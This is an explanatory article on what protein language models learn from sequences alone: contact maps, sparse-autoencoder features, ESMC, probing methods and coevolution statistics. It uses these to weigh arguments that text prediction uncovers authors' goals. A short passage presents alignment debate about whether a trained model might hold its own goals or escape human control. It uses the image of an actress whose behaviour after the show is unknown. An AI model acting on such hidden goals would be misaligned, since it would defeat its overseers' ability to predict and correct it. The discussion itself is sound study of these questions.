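# What protein and other scientific sequence models show about what prediction learns

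## What is the argument from protein models to text models?

A protein language model is a neural network that learns to predict amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, from the amino acids around them. It trains only on amino acid sequences, with no data on the proteins' shape or function. Researchers have nonetheless found information about both in these networks' internal states. Some writers on artificial intelligence take this as evidence about networks that learn to predict text, such as the GPT models behind ChatGPT. They reason that if predicting sequences was enough to uncover the structure of proteins, then predicting text should be enough to uncover the causes of text, many of which are people with goals.

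### Proteins and their sequences

A protein is a chain of amino acids. Living things build almost all their proteins from twenty kinds of amino acid, and biologists write each kind as a letter, so a protein can be written as a string of typically a few hundred letters. In the cell, the chain folds. Amino acids that repel water tend to pack into the interior, opposite charges attract, and many proteins settle into one shape that they need to do their work. Folding brings together amino acids that are far apart in the string. Two that end up close to each other form a contact, and a full list of contacts largely determines the shape. Measuring a shape in the laboratory is slow, while reading a sequence is cheap, so biologists have hundreds of millions of sequences but only a few hundred thousand measured structures.

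Proteins also come in families, sets that descend from a common ancestor and usually resemble each other in sequence and shape. Biologists compare the members of a family in a table called an alignment, which has one sequence per row, shifted so that corresponding positions share a column. Some columns vary together. Suppose that position 30 holds a positively charged amino acid, position 85 holds a negatively charged one, and the two touch in the folded protein. A mutation that makes position 30 negative pushes the two apart, and the protein may stop working unless another mutation makes position 85 positive. After millions of years, most surviving members of the family have opposite charges at the two positions. Biologists call such correlated change coevolution and use it to guess contacts from an alignment alone, although shared ancestry can also produce correlations between positions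 that never touch.

Physically, a protein's sequence causes its shape, and the shape affects which sequences exist only through natural selection, because organisms with badly folded proteins leave fewer descendants.

### What the training rewards

Protein models and text models both learn by predicting symbols in a sequence. For text, the symbols are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In next-symbol prediction, the network reads the sequence from one end and at each step gives a probability to every symbol that could come next. In masked prediction, engineers hide some symbols and the network gives probabilities for the gaps, using the symbols on both sides. GPT models use next-symbol prediction, and protein models use either method. The sequence supplies the right answers, so nobody has to label the data.

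The network is usually scored by log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the symbol that actually appears. The loss is measured in bits if the logarithm is base 2. In the earlier example of two charged positions, suppose that position 85 is negative in half the family and positive in the other half. A network that ignores the rest of the sequence can do no better than give each charge a probability of 0.5, so its loss is always 1 bit. Suppose also that nine members in ten have opposite charges at positions 30 and 85. A network that takes position 30 into account can give the opposite charge a probability of 0.9. Its loss is then 0.15 bits in nine cases out of ten and 3.32 bits in the tenth, or 0.47 bits on average. Connecting the two positions therefore lowers the average loss by about half a bit. Because training repeatedly adjusts the network to lower its average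 loss, the network can learn the connection without any information about contacts.

A network could gain the full half bit, though, by learning only the correlation, without representing its cause, which is that two charges sit side by side in the folded molecule. If anything leads a network to represent causes too, it is probably the need to use its capacity economically. Millions of correlations across thousands of protein families come from a smaller number of facts about how chains fold, so a network of limited size may do better by representing something like a contact once than by storing every correlation separately. Researchers have to look inside real networks to check whether they do this.

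Researchers look at activations, the numbers that the network computes at each layer between its input and its prediction. A probe is a small, separate model that predicts some property from these activations, such as whether two positions in a protein touch. Researchers train the probe on proteins whose structure they know and test it on others. If a very simple probe succeeds, the activations contain the information in an accessible form. Researchers use structural labels only for the probe, after the network has finished its own training. A successful probe does not establish that the network uses the information when it predicts.

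### From Sutskever to the protein example

The general claim about prediction came before the appeal to proteins in this debate. In a March 2023 interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggested to Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, that a network trained to predict human text might match people but never surpass them. Sutskever disagreed. He said that predicting the next token well requires understanding the "underlying reality" that produced it. He granted that the network learns statistics, but argued that compressing those statistics requires understanding what produces them. People produce text, and they have thoughts, feelings and ideas, all of which he thought a network could deduce by learning to predict the next token. He added that a network that models ordinary people well enough could extrapolate, up to a point, to a hypothetical person of far greater insight. He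 argued from what the task requires and cited no experiment.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, took up the idea within weeks in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023). He credited Sutskever with the idea that learning to predict text is learning to predict "the causal processes of which the text is a shadow", and added cases in which predicting a text is harder than writing it. For example, the internet probably contains a list in which each line gives the product of two prime numbers and then the two primes. A person can write such a line by picking two primes and multiplying them, but a network given only the product has to factor it to predict the primes, which is extremely hard for large numbers. Another example is a page that prints hashes, each followed by the original text. A hash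 function turns any text into a string of apparent gibberish, and cryptographers design these functions so that nobody can work backwards, which makes the page easy to produce but almost impossible to predict.

More ordinary text can also be harder to predict than to write. The results section of a scientific paper reports findings that the researchers may not have foreseen. A writer may spend days revising an essay, but the network has to predict each word in a fixed number of steps. A good predictor also has to work out which mistakes a particular person will make, which is different from being prone to those mistakes itself.

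These cases support the claim that the prediction objective keeps rewarding improvement past the level of the people who wrote the text, but they do not establish that any network gets there. Yudkowsky himself wrote that GPT would obviously fail on large primes. A network trained on pages of hashes will most likely learn that gibberish tends to precede something that looks like a password, and stop improving there. One commenter accused the post of a motte-and-bailey, announcing a bold claim and defending a modest one, because its title is about what GPTs *are* and its argument is about the task that trains them. The complaint seems fair, since training can reward a network for recovering a cause without the network ever recovering it. Proteins are attractive as evidence because researchers can compare what a protein network has learned with structures that they have measured independently.

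The protein example entered the argument later that year, in the comments on *Alignment Implications of LLM Successes*, which Zack M. Davis published on 21 October 2023. The post is a dialogue between Doomimir, who thinks that advanced AI will almost certainly escape human control, and Simplicia, who finds GPT-4's behaviour moderately encouraging. Davis wrote both parts and did not commit himself to Simplicia's view. One reader complained that both characters focused too much on language models. The reader argued that these models gain their abilities from data in which humans have already worked out how to do things, and so remain dependent on what humans can do.

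Another commenter, ReaderM, answered no. Language models "only see results not processes", ReaderM wrote, so they cannot just be copying how humans do things. As evidence, ReaderM linked a paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in which a network trained only on protein sequences came to represent biological structure and function in its inner layers without being taught to. ReaderM concluded that a language model tries to "predict the computation that led to those results". ReaderM also linked to ProGen, a protein language model that generates new sequences for a requested function. Humans cannot go from function to protein like that, ReaderM wrote, so the model cannot have learned the skill from them.

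The first reader objected that protein models are no different from text models, since they learn from what evolution has figured out, just as text models learn from what humans have figured out. This reader said a model trained on random sequences would not learn how biology works. ReaderM at first insisted that it "would work just fine". The first reader then asked whether a network would end up representing how biology works if it were trained on strings in which each letter was drawn independently and with equal probability from the twenty amino-acid letters. ReaderM conceded at once and said it had been a misunderstanding.

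For strings of amino acids chosen uniformly at random, the best possible prediction gives every letter a probability of one in twenty. The average loss is then 4.32 bits per letter, which more training or computing power can't lower. Real protein sequences are more predictable because natural selection has eliminated most of the alternatives. Anything a protein model learns about folding comes from the patterns that selection left in the data.

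After the concession, ReaderM fell back on a broader position, arguing that no person has to have figured anything out as long as "the Universe" has. On this account, a predictor is limited by everything in the world that shaped the data, and the intelligence of the people who typed it is only one part of that. ReaderM gave examples like Yudkowsky's, including hashes and experimental results, and added stock prices. The other reader replied that neural networks will not learn to invert hashes, which people designed to resist inversion, and that for the richest data we have, the relevant cause *is* human intelligence.

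Both had a point. Proteins show that a network can pick up regularities that no human supplied, which counts against the idea that human knowledge limits what a network can learn. But the regularities have to be in the data, and the network has to be able to recover them with a feasible amount of computation. Hashes fail the second condition. The ProGen example is also weaker than ReaderM suggested. Alex Carlin, who works with protein models, points out that an earlier statistical model had assigned the functional labels and family memberships to ProGen's 280 million training sequences. ProGen therefore did not learn the link from function to sequence from sequences alone. Carlin adds that, in his experience, such models are mainly useful for comparing proteins and estimating the effects of mutations, rather than for making new proteins.

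ReaderM argued about how capable a predictor can become, but said little about what goals it would have. The argument needs several more steps to get from proteins to the goals of authors, and from there to how a machine behaves.

### Five claims in one inference

Written out, the full argument makes five claims:

1. Protein language models encode the structure of proteins.
2. In encoding it, they model the cause of the sequences, and not only correlations among the letters.
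3. Training by prediction does this in general, whatever the data.
4. For text, the causes that a network learns include the goals of the authors.
5. A network that models goals will act on them.

A person can accept any of these and reject the next, and most participants in the debate do stop somewhere.

Hardly anyone in this argument disputes that protein models encode structure. Even ReaderM's opponent took that for granted. The difficulty is the word "cause", which for a protein sequence could refer to the physics of folding, the history of mutation and selection, or biologists' habit of sequencing some organisms far more than others. *Protein Language Model Fitness Is a Matter of Preference* (2024) examined hundreds of experiments that measured the effects of many mutations on a protein, and described it as unclear whether these models "capture true biological patterns or artifacts of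 the training data". The models predicted the effects of mutations less accurately when they had given the natural protein an unusually high or low probability. A model of folding physics would have no obvious reason to behave that way.

ReaderM and the other reader also disagreed about why a network trained to predict results would learn their causes. The other reader argued that a simple function approximates the process behind the data well, and that networks tend to settle on simple functions. ReaderM replied that training keeps whatever works, simple or convoluted. That reply leaves ReaderM's own position short of support, because if many functions predict the data equally well, something other than predictive success has to favour the one that mirrors the cause. The exact conditions under which low loss forces a network to recover a cause are a mathematical question.

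Sutskever's 2023 answer commits him to the general claim about prediction, which still has prominent defenders. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, replied to people who dismiss AI systems as mere next-token predictors in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, published by April 2026. He compares prediction training with evolution, which selected human brains for survival and reproduction, yet a person doing a sum is not thinking about reproduction. Many neuroscientists hold that the brain, too, learns largely by predicting its next sensations, and Alexander suggests that a child learns addition partly because knowing how to add is the only way to predict what the teacher will say after "three plus three is". By the same reasoning, he writes, the inside of an AI "probably looks like a world-model".

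His concrete evidence comes from a study by Anthropic researchers of how the company's model Claude predicts where a line of text will break. They found that the network tracks its position in the line along a helix in a six-dimensional space, and compares that position with the expected length of the line by rotating one such curve against another. This is a real parallel to the protein case, because no one labelled character counts for the network. But an author's purpose is much harder to infer from the text than a line break, since the network can find its position by counting characters and estimate the line's width from earlier lines.

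*The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, which appeared in the newsletter AGI Friday by July 2026, makes a more modest claim. It argues only that predicting a text can be much harder than producing it, so the smartest human author doesn't set an upper limit on a predictor's ability. Yudkowsky made the same point in 2023, and it doesn't depend on any view of what networks contain.

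Davis's two characters come close to agreeing that text models learn something about authors' aims. Simplicia calls GPT-4's behaviour a statistical mirror of human common sense, and Doomimir says any smart AI will be able to predict how humans do things. Sutskever included thoughts and feelings among the things prediction can uncover, and Yudkowsky described GPT-4's task as modelling what the writer was thinking.

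Simplicia and Doomimir disagree about what this implies for the machine's own behaviour. Simplicia holds that "a simulation of an agent is an agent", and sees training on human data as the way to get a system that works with people. Doomimir compares the model to an alien actress who is captured and forced to perform in a play. She can learn to speak an obedient character's lines perfectly, but nobody can tell from the script what she will do after the show. Yudkowsky leans towards Doomimir's view in his post. He would find it surprising if GPTs ended up thinking as humans do, because predicting humans is a different and harder task than being one. Sutskever is optimistic about the models' abilities because of the same premise.

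Simplicia objects that the alien had drives before she was given a script, and nothing comparable is known to exist in a language model. A commenter under *Alignment Implications of LLM Successes* went further and denied that there is an actress at all. The commenter wrote that from GPT-2 to GPT-4 the models became far more intelligent without coming any closer to wanting something, because the training objective "does not require the model to be an agent". Another reader replied that the easiest way to solve some prediction problems is to go and find the answer, as a human would. The commenter answered that a network in training cannot do this because it must output its prediction immediately. A third view in the thread is that the base model, meaning the network after prediction training alone, simulates many characters and that later training draws out one dominant personality.

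The systems people use in 2026 have all had such later training. In 2024 a reviewer of Yudkowsky's post called the question of what a model could do after learning only from human text "academic", because companies were already adding synthetic data and training on human feedback. This is a reasonable caution about the step from modelling goals to acting on them, since an objective that a deployed assistant pursues could have come from later training as well as from prediction.

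## What do protein language models encode about structure and function?

ReaderM linked a paper by Alexander Rives and colleagues, first posted in 2019 and published in final form in 2021. They trained a network on 250 million protein sequences by masked prediction, froze its weights, and then fitted linear probes to its activations. A linear probe only multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results, so it does little computation of its own. The probes still recovered secondary structure, which is the local shape of the chain (mostly spirals called helices and flatter stretches called strands), along with some of the contacts between distant positions. Probes fitted to untrained networks of the same design did worse. This comparison was necessary because even a network with random weights passes along information about its input that a probe can use.

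### Contacts in the attention maps

Rives and colleagues used a transformer, the same kind of network as GPT. In each layer, every position in the sequence draws information from other positions, and the network computes weights, called attention, for how much it draws from each. A layer has several attention heads, which compute their own weights in parallel, so for a protein of 200 amino acids each head produces a 200-by-200 table, or attention map. A protein's contacts can also be written as a table of pairs of positions, so researchers can check how well the two tables match.

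In *BERTology Meets Biology*, Vig, Madani and colleagues (2020) measured how often attention links amino acids that are in contact, using five networks and 5,000 proteins. They counted two amino acids as in contact if they lay within 8 ångströms (less than a millionth of a millimetre) of each other in the folded protein and at least six positions apart in the sequence. They kept only attention weights above 0.3 and calculated what share of them linked amino acids in contact. In the best attention head of each network, that share was between 44.5% and 63.2%, while contacts make up 1.3% of all pairs in the data.

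The 63.2% head is the best of 480 in its network, so it will look good partly by luck, but luck alone doesn't explain a gap of this size. To account for luck, Vig and colleagues corrected their significance tests for the number of heads and compared the results with copies of the networks in which they had shuffled the attention weights.

Some attention heads also focus on positions that matter for function. Binding sites, where a protein attaches to other molecules, make up 4.8% of positions, yet one network had 22 heads that put over half of their strong attention there. The result varied across the five networks, and in one of them the best head reached only 15.1%. Another head put 64% of its attention on positions that the cell chemically modifies after building the protein, although these make up only 0.8% of the total.

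These patterns are what one would expect if attention helps the networks predict hidden amino acids. An amino acid that touches a hidden position is a good clue to what belongs there, as in the example of the two charges. Binding sites change little while the rest of a sequence evolves, so they are a good clue to what kind of protein it is. But Vig and colleagues called their analyses "purely associative" and did not claim that the attention they measured caused the networks' predictions.

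Later in 2020, Rao, Meier, Rives and colleagues turned attention maps into a working contact predictor in *Transformer Protein Language Models Are Unsupervised Structure Learners*. The maps came from ESM-1b, a transformer with 650 million parameters (adjustable numbers) that Rives and others had trained by masked prediction.

Their method starts from a single sequence, with no alignment. They run it through ESM-1b and collect all 660 attention maps. They make each map symmetric, so that attention from position 30 to position 85 counts together with attention from 85 to 30. Some positions have high weights with everything, so they subtract from each entry the amount that its row and column averages would lead one to expect. Each pair of positions then has 660 numbers, one per head, and a logistic regression converts them into a probability of contact:

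p(contact between i and j) = σ(β₀ + β₁a₁(i,j) + … + β₆₆₀a₆₆₀(i,j))

Here aₖ(i,j) is the corrected attention between positions i and j in head k, βₖ is the regression's weight for that head, and σ is a function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The fitting procedure penalises large weights, which pushes most of them to zero. It selected 102 of the 660 heads.

Rao and colleagues fitted the weights on 20 proteins with known structures and tested the result on 14,842 others. For a protein of length L, they took the L most probable long-range pairs (at least 24 positions apart). On average, 41.1% of these pairs were real contacts, or about 123 of 300 in a protein of 300 amino acids.

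They compared this with Gremlin, an established program that fits a statistical model to an alignment of one protein family. The model has a term for each pair of columns that measures how strongly the two vary together. Gremlin needs a new alignment and fit for every family. Gremlin reached 31.3% with the sequences that ESM-1b had trained on, and 39.3% with the best alignments available, which included extra sequences from environmental samples.

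| Long-range contacts, from Rao and colleagues | Correct among top L |
|---|---|
| ESM-1b, regression fitted on 20 proteins | 41.1% |
| ESM-1b, regression fitted on one protein | 39.2% |
| ESM-1b, regression fitted on Gremlin's guesses for 20 families | 39.9% |
| ESM-1b, plain average of the 10 best heads | 38.5% |
| ESM-1b, single best head | 29.3% |
| TAPE (an earlier protein transformer), regression fitted on 20 proteins | 11.2% |
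| Gremlin, best alignments | 39.3% |
| Gremlin, same sequences as ESM-1b | 31.3% |

The lead over Gremlin at its best is small, and ESM-1b did better on only 55% of the test proteins. The regression's small contribution matters more for the question of what prediction learns. The regression only learns which attention heads to use. It has 661 adjustable numbers and no access to the amino acids, and it applies the same weights to every pair in every protein. It therefore cannot store how any particular protein folds, so whatever distinguishes one protein's contacts from another's has to come from the attention maps.

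One protein is usually enough for the fit, because a chain of 300 amino acids contains about 45,000 pairs. The 39.2% result was somewhat lucky, though. When Rao and colleagues repeated the fit 100 times with different single proteins, the average was 35.6% with a standard deviation of 8.9 points, so some proteins make poor examples. With 20 proteins, the standard deviation fell to 0.3 points.

The other results in the table also suggest that the regression isn't supplying the knowledge. If it were, it should do about as well on any transformer, but with the same 20 proteins it scored only 11.2% on TAPE. Averaging the ten best heads without the fitted weights lowered the score by less than three points. The researchers also fitted the regression to Gremlin's predictions, which come from sequences alone, so they used no measured structures until the final test. In a separate comparison, a probe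 of the kind Rives and colleagues had used gained only 1.5 points, even though it was fitted on 700 times as many structures.

Contact precision also rose as prediction improved during training. Rao and colleagues measured prediction by perplexity, the number of equally likely options that would produce the same average loss. Perplexity is 20 for a network that has learned nothing about amino acids, and lower for a better one. For each network, contact precision rose roughly linearly as perplexity fell. At equal perplexity, a 12-layer version encoded contacts as well as a 34-layer one.

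Most false positives were within a few positions of a true contact. In one protein where they weren't, the supposed errors were contacts between two copies of the chain, which pair up in the cell. Those pairs count as wrong when predictions are scored against contacts within a single chain, but natural selection still acts on them.

### Features that nobody asked for

A probe can find only what researchers thought to label. To see what else is in a network, they could look at its neurons one by one, but a single neuron usually responds to several unrelated things. Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to get around this. An autoencoder takes the activations at one position, re-expresses them as a much longer list of numbers called features, nearly all of which must be zero, and then tries to rebuild the original activations from that list. In one common version, for activations x:

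f = TopK(W₁(x − b)), x̂ = W₂f + b

TopK keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts the matrices W₁ and W₂ and the offset b to make the reconstruction x̂ as close to x as possible. Because only a few features can be active at once, each one tends to respond to something that recurs in the data, such as a type of binding site. The autoencoder learns these features without labels, and researchers then look at where each one is active to try to identify what it represents.

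Elana Simon and James Zou applied the method to ESM-2, the successor to ESM-1b, in *InterPLM* (2024). They compared features with biological annotations in protein databases and found up to 2,548 interpretable features in a layer, but at most 46 interpretable neurons. The autoencoder has far more features than the layer has neurons, which explains part of the difference. Still, a fifty-fold gap suggests that ESM-2 spreads most biological concepts over many neurons, and that inspecting individual neurons had greatly understated how many it encodes.

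Adams and colleagues (2025), in *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, found that networks represent a protein with a mixture of generic features, which appear across many kinds of protein, and features specific to one family. They also fitted linear probes to the features instead of the raw activations, so they could see which features a probe relied on to predict properties such as how well a protein withstands heat. Some of these features corresponded to sequence patterns that biologists already knew to matter. Others had no known function, and the researchers treat these as hypotheses about biology. Onkar Gujral and colleagues (2025) also recovered interpretable features from protein language models. The review *AI for Biologists* (2026) lists active sites, zinc-finger domains and disulfide bonds (chemical bridges between two parts of a chain) among the features that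 such studies have found.

Liu, Lei and colleagues point out in *ProtSAE* that a single feature often still mixes several concepts, and they propose using biological labels during the autoencoder's training to separate them. This may produce cleaner features, but it also makes them weaker evidence of what the protein model learned, because the labels help determine which features appear.

### ESMC and the claim of a world model

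The most ambitious work of this kind is a May 2026 preprint, *Language Modeling Materializes a World Model of Protein Biology*, by Salvatore Candido, Thomas Hayes and colleagues, including Rives and Rao. They work mainly at Biohub, a non-profit biomedical research organisation in California, which released the networks alongside the preprint.

The networks are called ESMC, short for ESM Cambrian. Biohub's *ESMC* model card lists three sizes, with 300 million, 600 million and 6 billion parameters, and the largest has 80 layers. Like their predecessors, they learned to fill in hidden amino acids. The main change was the training data. ESM-2 trained on about 50 million sequences, and ESMC on about 2.8 billion. Most of ESMC's sequences were metagenomic, meaning that researchers read DNA straight from soil, seawater or animal guts, often without knowing which organisms it came from. Biohub grouped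 sequences that were at least 70% identical so that heavily studied organisms would count for less. For the first million training steps, metagenomic sequences made up 64% of the data and the network processed stretches of up to 512 amino acids. For the last 500,000 steps, Biohub cut the metagenomic share to 37.5% and raised the maximum length to 2,048.

To measure the effect of scale, Candido and colleagues reused the test from ESM-1b. According to Yoo's slides on *Language Modeling Materializes a World Model of Protein Biology*, they fitted a logistic regression to the attention maps of 20 proteins and tested it on 20,775 others. Each tenfold increase in training computation raised contact precision by about the same number of points. Neurohive's *ESM Cambrian*, a summary of the preprint, reports that the results fit a straight line on a logarithmic scale with R² = 0.99 (1 would be a perfect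 fit), with no levelling off up to 6 billion parameters. ESM-2 had levelled off, which Yoo attributes to its smaller supply of sequences. The regression used 20 proteins for every network size, so extra supervision can't explain the improvement.

The researchers also fitted linear probes to each layer. Information about function, such as which reaction an enzyme speeds up, was easiest to read about three-quarters of the way through the largest network, in layers 50 to 60, while information about three-dimensional structure was easiest to read in the last layers. Neurohive interprets this as a hierarchy in which abstract function comes first and concrete geometry later. Another possibility is that the last layers must predict each hidden position, and contacts are useful for that, whereas the type of enzyme is more of an intermediate result. The probe results fit both explanations.

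To study features, Candido and colleagues concentrated on layer 60. Their autoencoder for that layer turns the 2,560 activations at each position into 16,384 features, of which up to 64 can be active. They then had AI agents describe each feature using about 195,000 annotated proteins, checking each description on proteins the agents had not used to write it. The features range from single amino acids, through short motifs and binding loops, to themes that span whole branches of life.

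One feature, number 6716, is active at the nucleophilic elbow, a sharp turn in the chain that holds the reactive atom in certain enzymes. The elbow evolved independently many times, in proteins with quite different overall shapes. The feature was active there in 75 of 99 enzymes, across 25 kinds of fold, which is good evidence that it represents something more general than membership of a single protein family. Neurohive's stronger claim, that the model discovered the biochemical principle for itself, is hard to establish from this count, because many of these enzymes share a short, recognisable amino-acid sequence around the elbow, and a feature could respond to that sequence without representing anything about what the elbow does. The count also doesn't measure how often the feature is active elsewhere.

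The number of features depends partly on the size of autoencoder that researchers choose. Biohub's *ESMC Sparse Autoencoders* explains that a small autoencoder may have one feature for all metal-binding sites, while a larger one has separate features for zinc fingers, iron-sulfur clusters and calcium-binding loops. It would therefore be a mistake to say that ESMC has 16,384 concepts. The feature descriptions also need careful interpretation. The interpretability company Goodfire fitted its own dictionary of features to the same layer. Its *ESM-C layer 60 manifolds* warns that the labels record what tends to occur together with a feature and are "not causal claims".

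A more practical check is to use the features to predict experimental results. A linear model using 108 of them predicted how mutations change the activity of an enzyme called Src, with a rank correlation of 0.74 between predicted and measured activity. This is still a probe, because someone fitted the linear model to the features, but the activity measurements come from a laboratory, not from the database annotations that produced the labels.

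Biohub also built a structure predictor, ESMFold2, on top of the 6-billion-parameter ESMC network. It kept ESMC's weights fixed and trained a second network that takes in the activations from all 80 layers, refines them into a table of relationships between positions, and converts the table into coordinates for each atom. Neurohive reports that on a test of predicting how antibodies attach to their targets, ESMFold2 succeeded in 50% of cases using single sequences, while Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3 succeeded in 47% using alignments. Each figure has a margin of 2 points, so the two are close to tied. Biohub's *A world model of protein biology* describes ESMFold2 as matching or exceeding AlphaFold 3 across a range of tests, while the newsletter article *Biological Molecules as Language* says that it "approaches" AlphaFold 3.

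For medicine, that difference matters less than the fact that the system works. Researchers ran it in reverse to design new proteins to bind five targets in cancer and immunology. Biohub (2026) reports that 36–88% of the small designed proteins bound their targets in the laboratory, depending on the target, as did 15–29% of the antibody-based designs. The successful designs had little similarity to sequences in public databases, so the system was probably not retrieving known binders.

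ESMFold2 is harder to use as evidence about what *prediction* learns, because its second network is large and trained on structures, so some of its accuracy will come from that training. The best evidence that ESMC contributes is that ESMFold2 became more accurate as more computation was used to train ESMC. ESMFold2's success without an alignment also suggests that ESMC contributes, because the information an alignment normally supplies must come from another source, and ESMC is the obvious candidate.

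Biohub uses the phrase "world model" in two senses. It applies the phrase to the whole release, which it describes as "a scientific engine for prediction, design, and discovery", and also to something inside the network. On that second account, the patterns that selection leaves in sequences reflect the physical rules that decide which proteins work, and a network trained to predict enough sequences internalises those rules. The technology podcast Latent Space uses the phrase in a third sense, calling ESMC the world model and ESMFold2 a structure-prediction head attached to it.

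In the stricter sense, a world model is an internal representation of a system's state and rules that the network uses to make its predictions. The contact maps and features are good evidence about state, because they show that ESMC computes a lot about what a protein looks like and does from its sequence. The evidence about rules is weaker. Working binders show that the combined system captures something real about which surfaces stick together, but half of that system learned from measured structures. Contrary to Biohub, *AI for Biologists* holds that a protein language model can predict contacts without representing the forces that make a chain fold. Every result so far is compatible with both positions, because a readout of contacts looks the same whether the network computed them from forces or from statistical patterns in protein families.

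### What a successful probe can establish

Whether the network uses what it represents is a separate question, and probes can mislead about it in two ways. The first is that the probe may compute the structure itself. A powerful enough program could predict the structure from the bare sequence of letters, since the sequence largely determines it, but that wouldn't mean the letters already represented the structure. The more a probe can compute, the weaker its success is as evidence about the network.

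In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a check for this in probes of text models. Researchers also train the same probe on a control task with arbitrary labels. For proteins, they could assign a random label to each of the 8,000 possible three-letter fragments and train the probe to predict it. The network can't have learned these labels, so a probe that predicts them well must have memorised them. The probe's accuracy on the real task is therefore evidence about the network only to the extent that it exceeds the accuracy on the control.

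By this standard, Rao and colleagues' regression is about as safe as a probe can be, and ESMFold2 is near the other extreme. Linear probes on thousands of activations fall in between. The untrained networks in the study by Rives and colleagues served a similar purpose to a control task.

Probes can also detect information that the network never uses, such as a protein's resistance to heat, if the network computes it only as a by-product. Vig and colleagues found a hint of this problem when they probed the same network in two places. Information about contacts built up gradually over many layers in the activations, but appeared only in the last one or two layers in the attention weights. They took the activations to show what the model encodes, though not necessarily how it uses that information. Contact information in the attention weights is closer to being used, since attention sets how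 much information passes between two positions. But even a high weight may pass along very little, depending on what the network sends.

Researchers have to intervene in a network to find out whether it uses a piece of information. In feature steering, they raise or lower one feature while the network is running and check whether the output changes as the feature's description would suggest. *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) steered features in the 3-billion-parameter version of ESM-2, which supplies the activations for ESMFold, an earlier structure predictor. This gave some control over properties of the predicted structure. The result is stronger evidence than a correlation because it shows that ESMFold's folding network depends on the features. But that network learned from structures, so a change in the predicted shape doesn't show that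 ESM-2 relies on the features to predict amino acids.

Nainani, Reimer and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic evidence that motif-gated domain recognition drives contact prediction*, went further in tracing which features matter, using a sudden jump in the accuracy of ESM-2's contact maps. When most of a protein is hidden, the network fails to identify the contacts between two distant segments, but it succeeds once a few more amino acids are visible. For a bacterial enzyme called MetXA, revealing two more amino acids raised the score from 0.02 to 0.58, where 1 is complete recovery. For a second protein, TOP2, revealing four more raised it from 0.06 to 0.86.

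That gave Nainani and colleagues two nearly identical inputs with very different results. They ran the network on the input that succeeds, replaced the value of one feature at one position with its value from the input that fails, and measured how much of the score was lost. They did this for eight layers, using autoencoders that Adams and colleagues had trained. The eight layers contain about 13 million combinations of feature and position. In MetXA, they could set all but 2,401 of these to their values from the failed run and still keep 70% of the score. In TOP2, they needed to leave only 1,801 unchanged.

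In an early layer, many of the features that mattered were active on very short patterns, for instance at the position two places before the amino acid isoleucine. In later layers, many were active on whole domains, the self-contained units from which larger proteins are built. When the researchers disabled the early features, the later ones weakened, so it seems that ESM-2 uses short patterns to recognise the domain and needs the domain to predict the contacts. In MetXA, disabling the domain features of layer 8 removed nearly half of the score that this layer's features had to account for. Most of that loss came from features for kinds of domain other than MetXA's own, and the researchers suggest that the network compares the protein with related folds.

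Two proteins are a small sample, and the autoencoders miss part of what the network does. In TOP2, the portion of layer 8 that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct was enough on its own to bring the score to 0.59. Nainani and colleagues also measured the effect on contact maps, not on the network's predictions of hidden amino acids, so their experiment shows what ESM-2's information about contacts depends on, but not how much those predictions depend on that information. It is still the most direct evidence in this group of studies about how a protein language model infers a contact, and in both proteins the model did this by recognising a familiar kind of domain.

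## Have these models learned the physics of folding or the record of evolution?

ESM-2 could correctly predict a contact by computing how the chain would fold from the properties of its amino acids, or by matching parts of the sequence to patterns from its training data. To distinguish these explanations, researchers need inputs for which physics and the evolutionary record lead to different predictions.

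### How a contact leaves its mark on a family

Suppose that a family has 1,000 known members, and that positions 30 and 85 hold charged amino acids in the proportions used earlier. The counts would look like this:

| | Position 85 negative | Position 85 positive |
|---|---|---|
| Position 30 positive | 450 | 50 |
| Position 30 negative | 50 | 450 |

If the two positions varied independently, each cell would hold about 250. Mutual information measures the departure from independence:

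I = Σ p(a,b) log₂ [p(a,b) / (p(a)p(b))]

In this example, the mutual information is 0.9 × log₂(0.45/0.25) + 0.1 × log₂(0.05/0.25), or 0.53 bits. The network's average loss fell by the same amount in the earlier example, from 1 bit to 0.47. The prediction objective therefore rewards a network for finding the same statistic biologists use to look for contacts.

Mutual information alone is a poor guide to which positions in a protein are in contact. Burger and van Nimwegen (2010), in *Disentangling Direct from Indirect Co-Evolution of Residues in Protein Alignments*, found that most pairs of positions, even among those that are strongly correlated, are far apart in the folded protein. Shared ancestry is one reason. Another is that if position A touches B and B touches C, A and C can be correlated without touching each other.

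Suppose positions A and B in a protein touch, B and C touch, and each of these pairs has opposite charges in 90% of the protein family. A and C never touch, but they have the same charge whenever both pairs follow the rule or both break it, which happens in 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the family. That gives A and C a mutual information of 0.32 bits. If two other positions, D and E, touch but have opposite charges in only 75% of the family, their mutual information is 0.19 bits, so a ranking by mutual information would put the false contact above the real one. Burger and van Nimwegen found that such chains of contacts are very common in real proteins and explain a large share of the correlations between distant positions.

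The usual remedy is to model all positions at once. A Potts model, which biologists borrowed from statistical physics, gives every possible sequence x a probability:

P(x) = (1/Z) exp( Σᵢ hᵢ(xᵢ) + Σᵢ<ⱼ Jᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) )

The single-site term hᵢ(a) is high if amino acid a is common at position i for reasons unrelated to other positions. The pair term Jᵢⱼ(a,b) is high if a at position i and b at position j occur together more often than the rest of the model would predict. Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. For the chain, the pair terms for A–B and B–C are +1.1 when the charges are opposite and −1.1 when they are equal, and all other terms are zero. Opposite charges are then e^2.2, or about nine times, as likely as equal ones, which gives the 90%. The model also reproduces the 82% agreement between A and C, although it has no term connecting them. Fitting all the pair terms together thus lets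 researchers separate direct from indirect correlations, and the strongest terms tend to correspond to contacts. Gremlin, the program that ESM-1b narrowly beat, fits a model of this kind to each family.

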